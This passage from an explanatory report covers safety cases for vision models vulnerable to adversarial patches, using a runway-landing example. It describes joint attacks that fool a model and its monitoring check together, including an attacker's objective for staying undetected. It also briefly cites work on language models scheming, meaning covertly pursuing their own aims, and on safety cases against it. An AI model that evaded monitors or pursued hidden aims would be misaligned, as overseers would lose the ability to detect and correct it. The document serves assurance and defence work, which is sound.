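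Formal verification also requires the network's weights, which a company building on another developer's model may not have. Smoothing and masking require only the ability to run the model, but they multiply the computation needed for each answer.

For the carmaker with the vulnerable sign reader, the choice depends on how common attacks are. The patch defence adds 5.5 errors per 100 clean signs. Suppose attackers can always fool the undefended network, and can fool the defended one on the 40% of signs without a proof. The defence then prevents 60 errors per 100 attacked signs, so it reduces the total only if the attacked share of signs, *a*, satisfies

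$$60a>5.5(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a>0.084$$

Attackers would have to reach about one sign in twelve. Errors at stop signs may be so dangerous that the carmaker accepts the trade anyway, but checking the camera against a map would probably protect more people at less cost.

Conventional safeguards have a clearer advantage in the other examples. The scan reader's signed images and the warehouse truck's laser scanner work regardless of the size of the attacker's change, whereas a robustness proof only covers changes up to a certain size. For the landing system, engineers could apply formal verification to the monitor instead of the camera network. The monitor's rule is a simple comparison, so they can prove that it withdraws the guidance whenever the two positions differ by more than a set distance, whatever pattern someone lays on the grass.

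## Writing the residual-risk argument and limiting the certificate's claim

After the tests and proofs, the company with the camera landing system still has to explain in its safety case why an authority should approve the system with a weakness that training has only partly removed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the landing system is acceptably safe". Evidence establishes a fact, such as an attack's success rate in a test. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and for a residual vulnerability it is the hardest part to write.

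### Choosing the claim

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes three claims that could justify using an AI component that sometimes fails:

- The rest of the system can tolerate any output from the AI.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other components or people prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but using it prevents or reduces larger risks.

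None of these claims requires the attack to have stopped working. The warehouse truck with a laser scanner fits the claim about prevention, and the collision-avoidance system TCAS II fits the claim about larger risks. But as Adelard points out, a system that is safe whatever the AI does would also be safe with a random number generator in its place, so the applicant still has to show that the AI is worth having.

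For the landing system, the company might claim that its position check prevents harm by withdrawing the guidance when the camera is wrong. The argument should begin by describing the vulnerability and the attacker. The vulnerability is the whole class of attacks in which a printed sheet, up to a stated size and within a stated distance of the runway, makes the model report the runway in the wrong place. The description of the attacker should cover the budget and any other equipment that the position check depends on and the attacker can interfere with. An applicant who leaves out that equipment will probably overrate the check.

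### Building the case with AMLAS

The best-known method for writing such a case is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages that run alongside development. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template diagram that the developer fills in for its own product. The diagram divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, reports that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence.

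The table adds what a developer would need at each stage for the runway attack.

| Stage | What AMLAS requires | What to add for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the component, based on the hazards of the whole system | Wrong guidance caused by an attacker, as a hazard |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | A limit on attack success for a stated attacker budget |
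| 3. Data | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification | Attacks that the development team has never seen |
| 4. Training | A log of design decisions and their reasons | A list of the attacks used in targeted training |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests, proofs or both | Adaptive attacks on the final model |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests, recorded assumptions and monitoring | Attacks on the model and the position check together |

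Without these additions, a developer could complete all six stages and never test an attack. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the example of a car that must detect stop signs. The model must detect a sign correctly in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. For robustness, it must also perform well in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Experts choose these conditions to cover what the car is likely to encounter, and a sticker designed to fool the model is not among them. Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect verification data with "an adversarial mindset", but only within the system's intended use. In the stop-sign example, this means difficult natural images, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

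AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, rightly advises keeping verification data from developers, who would otherwise tend to find techniques that handle those particular samples instead of making the model generalise. A developer who trains on the attacks used to test the model makes this mistake.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the acceptable level of risk from the safety process for the whole system. It lets a developer set weaker requirements for the model if a conventional component provides redundancy. The company can therefore use AMLAS to support a claim about the camera model, but it needs a wider argument to show that the position check works against an attacker.

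### The runway example in figures

The figures in this example are illustrative. Before targeted training, an adaptive attack with a printed patch made the camera report the wrong position on 95% of approaches. After the training, the figure is 30%. The position check compares the camera's result with satellite navigation and misses 1% of the camera's errors. The chance that an attempt gives the pilot wrong guidance without a warning is

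$$P(\text{wrong})\times P(\text{missed}\mid\text{wrong})=0.30\times 0.01=0.003$$

or 0.3%. The check does far more than the training. It reduces the rate a hundredfold, whereas the training reduces it about threefold. Even with the untrained model, the check would keep the rate below 1%.

The 1% miss rate holds only for the kind of error on which the company measured it. If the testers attacked only the camera, it doesn't cover someone who attacks the check as well. That person might broadcast counterfeit satellite signals that move the satellite position in the same direction as the camera's. A subtler attacker could design a pattern that shifts the camera's position by slightly less than the difference the check tolerates. Suppose such an attack makes the check miss 50% of the errors:

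$$0.30\times 0.50=0.15$$

Now 15% of attempts give wrong guidance without a warning, fifty times the earlier rate, although the company has changed neither the model nor the check. This is also about 16 times the rate for the untrained model with a working check. Testers therefore have to attack the model and its controls together.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gives the mathematical form of such an attack for a model with a built-in attack detector. With a single detector score *D*, which is high when an input looks suspicious, the attacker solves

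$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\big[-L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)+\beta\,D(x+\delta)\big]$$

The loss *L* is high when the model is wrong, so the attacker looks for a change that makes *L* high and *D* low. The weight *β* sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. For the landing system, *D* would be the distance between the camera's position and the satellite position.

A joint attack can defeat some controls but not others. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks easily bypassed the patch detector SAC but left another, PAD, largely unaffected. In *SpaNN* (2025), patches adjusted to evade a detector lost much of their effect on the model, and that effect fell faster than the detection rate. Evading the check might likewise reduce the attack's success rate against the runway camera from 30% to 12%. If the check still missed half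 the errors, the combined rate would be 6% instead of 15%. The company should therefore measure the combined rate directly, by counting approaches with wrong guidance and no warning, rather than multiply rates from separate tests.

A physical demonstration of a defence can leave open whether it would catch an attack designed to evade it. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of several vision models run on the same scene. In a road test, a printed stop sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a model that outlines objects still found the sign, and the disagreement exposed the attack. The researchers had designed that sign to fool only the object detector. They tested a joint attack separately, so the road test doesn't show whether the defence would catch a printed sign designed to fool both models.

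The same caution applies to a real counterpart of the landing system. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) describes a system that estimates an aircraft's position from runway images and rejects faulty results with a consistency test adapted from satellite navigation. The test should catch many errors that put parts of the runway in incompatible places. But it uses the same camera image as the model, so a pattern that shifted the whole runway consistently might pass. The company still needs an instrument that doesn't depend on the camera. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) mentions two that airliners already use, GPS and the radio-based Instrument Landing System. If the position check used both, an attacker would have to interfere with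 two radio systems as well as fool the vision model.

To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, the testers need about 300 camera errors without a single miss. If the attack succeeds 30% of the time, they need about 1,000 attacked approaches, most of them probably in a simulator.

Nor is 0.3% per attempt a low figure when one sheet of printed material attacks every arriving aircraft. With 200 approaches a day, it gives 0.6 undetected errors a day, and the joint attack gives 30. The company could limit this by suspending the guidance at a runway for all aircraft as soon as the check catches one error there. Harm can then occur only if the check misses the first error, so the chance of at least one undetected error before the suspension is

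$$\frac{0.30\times 0.01}{0.30}=1\%,\qquad \frac{0.30\times 0.50}{0.30}=50\%$$

The camera's 30% cancels out. If the sheet stays in place, targeted training delays the first error but doesn't change the chance that the check will miss it. One drawback of the rule is that a harmless disagreement between instruments would also suspend the guidance.

After the joint test, the company can no longer base approval for landings in cloud on this check. It can build a stronger check and repeat the test, or ask for a narrower approval in which the guidance is only a supplement for pilots who can see the runway and land by eye.

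### Doubts that would defeat the argument

In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that would undermine a claim if it proved correct. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how outsiders can look for defeaters. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share. They were trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they also wrote counter-cases, structured arguments against approval.

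The reviewers found basic gaps in the argument, which did not define "severe harm" or explain which parts of Google would use the model. DeepMind had listed several defeaters but did not estimate the risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable. A list of limitations at the end of a report doesn't meet the standard set by Barrett and colleagues, who hold that doubts may remain in a safety-critical case only if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk from each.

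For the landing system, the list might begin like this:

| Doubt | Evidence that would address it |
|---|---|
| An attacker can fool the camera and the position check together | A joint attack with the full budget |
| A different attack works, such as projected light | A new search that doesn't start from printed sheets |
| Someone publishes a working pattern | A safety argument that holds even if copying is easy |
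| Pilots follow wrong guidance although they can see the runway | Simulator trials with pilots who don't expect an attack |
| An airport switches off a radio aid that the check needs | A rule that disables the guidance there |

A counter-case would combine several of these doubts. For example, a critic could argue that someone with a published pattern and a radio transmitter can mislead 15% of arriving aircraft, and that crews used to reliable guidance will be slow to distrust it. The company has to answer that whole argument, and testing the camera, the radio and the pilots separately may not be enough.

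Some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers say that this evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The applicant also has to justify not reducing the risk further. British health and safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written mainly for its new staff, takes the test from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about whether a coal mine should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending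 it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

The test therefore favours safety more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. It doesn't demand zero risk or every possible control. Aircraft designs have to meet airworthiness rules instead, so the warehouse truck is a better example. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the truck has no laser scanner and its model misses a worker in the patterned jacket 5% of the time. The truck then hits the worker in 2% of cases, and each collision counts as a loss of £2 million. The expected loss per attempt is

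$$0.05\times 0.02\times £2{,}000{,}000=£2{,}000$$

A scanner that prevents nearly all of this costs £20,000, so it pays for itself after ten attempts. If an inspector judged a cost grossly disproportionate once it exceeded three times the benefit, the employer could refuse the scanner only if it expected fewer than four attempts in the truck's lifetime. The factor of three is an assumption, since HSE sets no formula and says only that the factor should rise with the risk.

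Suppose another round of targeted training costs £5,000 and halves the miss rate, saving £1,000 per attempt. It pays for itself after five attempts and is better value for money than the scanner, but the employer can't choose it for that reason. HSE expects employers to choose the option with the lowest residual risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate, and rules out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". An employer's inability to afford a control isn't a valid reason to reject it either.

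The likelihood of an attack does count, because the House of Lords held in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990) that the likelihood of a risk must be weighed against the cost of eliminating it. That likelihood depends on the number of attempts, which is the hardest term to estimate. The calculation above doesn't need a precise estimate because it finds the number of attempts at which the decision would change.

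Several of HSE's other principles bear directly on surviving attacks:

- Employers must include risks from outside events if they can reduce the consequences, so they can't ignore the jacket because a stranger made it.
- A practice that everyone in an industry follows may still not be good practice. An employer can't defend retraining on known attacks just by pointing out that its competitors do the same.
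- If a control creates a different hazard, the employer must reduce that risk too. A scanner that makes the truck brake sharply could throw off its load, for instance.
- A control that costs too much everywhere may be reasonable at the places with the highest risk.
- Sound evidence that a hazard is significantly greater than people thought calls for stronger controls. A successful adaptive attack is evidence of this kind.

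### Who accepts the risk, and for how long

Somebody has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls this person the risk owner. The risk owner either accepts the risk or spends more on reducing it. Before that decision, developers in safety-critical industries have to document everything they did about the risk. Feakins and colleagues apply this to AI developers, using the example of a training method that reportedly cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. It should first test whether the rate stays under 1% in new tests, for the same reason that the landing company had to look beyond its fixed-attack results.

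At the landing company, the risk owner should be a named executive with the power to delay the product. An engineer without that power would only be recording someone else's decision. The company can pass a task to airlines only if crews know about the risk and can do the task. The authority then decides separately whether to approve the product.

The acceptance needs an end date and conditions that cancel it earlier. Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind's safety case because it didn't justify how long it would remain valid or describe the behaviour that would invalidate it. This mattered because developers deliberately improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on. For the landing system, outside changes are a bigger concern, such as better attack tools or the loss of a radio aid. The company might therefore write that its acceptance lapses after 12 months, or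 as soon as one of these things happens:

- Anyone changes the model, the camera or the position check.
- A tester or attacker succeeds with less effort than the stated budget.
- An attack from an untested class works.
- The position check records two unexplained disagreements at one runway within a week.

The condition about changes has to include retraining. Adelard notes that test results apply only to the tested version, and that developers should expect any change to the training to introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. Lee and colleagues add that a product built on another company's model may change in ways its maker can't control, so the maker can't promise to keep the approved version fixed.

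Monitoring can also reveal a hazard that nobody listed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Its use in clinics exposed hazardous conditions that its designers had missed, and the team had to reopen the hazard analysis. If nobody updates a safety case after approval, it becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

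### Do these certificates overstate robustness?

Critics can fairly say that certificates based on patched attacks claim more robustness than the evidence supports, often because people treat a result against one attack as a general result. KataGo's original attacker never beat the hardened network, but a retrained version did. Barrett and colleagues found a similar gap in DeepMind's evidence, which gave moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked this ability in real use. This criticism doesn't apply if the applicant claims only that the old attack no longer works. But buyers usually read the certificate and not the technical file, so the limit has to appear on the certificate.

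Developers also choose many of the attacks themselves, so they can pick ones they have already defended against. This criticism applies to most of the rules for aircraft, medical devices, vehicles and high-risk AI, because they leave the design of the attack test to the applicant. It applies much less to a Common Criteria evaluation, where independent evaluators search for attacks up to a stated level of effort.

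A third complaint is that a documented measure can be mistaken for an effective one. This complaint is justified wherever a rule requires adversarial training or a similar control but doesn't specify the result it must achieve. A provider can then show that it did the training, but the reviewer has nothing to compare the attacks' remaining success rate with. Feakins and colleagues object to AI developers' related habit of arguing that a system is safe because tests on release found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that crash-free tests are only part of the safety argument.

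Defenders of the certificates reply that an authority certifies acceptable risk and never promised robustness. This is a complete answer for the truck with the laser scanner. The safety argument gives the network no credit, so an inflated figure for its robustness changes nothing. It doesn't work for the scan reader, whose maker accepted at most 15 wrong readings a year and therefore needed an attack success rate of 10% or less. If the maker reports 5% from a fixed-attack test and the true figure is 30%, the device causes 25 wrong readings a year. The maker has then understated the risk by overstating the robustness:

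$$10+50\times 0.30=25$$

Authorities also approve ordinary products with known defects, often recorded in open problem reports. That precedent is useful when engineers know what triggers the defect and can limit its effect, as with the Boeing 787 generators that needed a regular restart. It gives weak support for accepting a vulnerability to attack, because an attacker can choose the trigger and invent new ones, unless a control limits the harm whichever trigger is used.

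Targeted training can make attacks harder to develop even if it doesn't stop them, and the results from Go support this. An applicant deserves credit for that when attackers have limited resources and must develop their own attacks, but not once someone publishes a pattern that works on the hardened model, because copying it takes almost no effort.

The criticism therefore applies to any certificate whose risk estimate depends on a fixed-attack test, but not to one that relies on a control that has survived a joint attack. Counting the existing certificates in each group would require the technical files, which are mostly confidential.

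### An overstated claim and a defensible one

The landing company could describe its results in this way:

> Adversarial training and an independent monitor make the landing system robust to adversarial patches, with a residual risk of 0.3%.

This sentence is misleading, even though the numbers behind it are real within the example. "Robust" doesn't specify an attacker. The monitor isn't independent if one person can deceive both the camera and the satellite receiver. The 0.3% is a per-attempt rate for attacks on the camera alone, so it doesn't measure risk, which also depends on how often people attack and what happens afterwards.

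Suppose simulator trials have also shown that pilots who can see the runway reliably ignore the wrong guidance. A defensible claim from the same evidence would be longer:

> Version 4 of the landing system is acceptably safe as a supplement for pilots who can see the runway and land by eye. It is not approved for landings in cloud. A printed sheet near the runway can still make the camera report the wrong position. Independent testers with a copy of the model and 300 GPU-days achieved this on 30% of simulated approaches. The position check missed 1% of these errors. When the testers also faked satellite signals, it missed 50%, so 15% of approaches under the combined attack had wrong guidance without a warning. The safety argument relies on the pilot's view of the runway and does not count adversarial training as a protection. Testers did not examine other classes of attack. This claim lapses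 after 12 months, or earlier if the system changes or someone finds an attack that needs fewer resources.

The company will probably dislike the second version, because a competitor with a less thorough test could advertise a better number. An authority can remove that disadvantage by requiring every certificate to state the attacker, the joint success rate and the expiry conditions.
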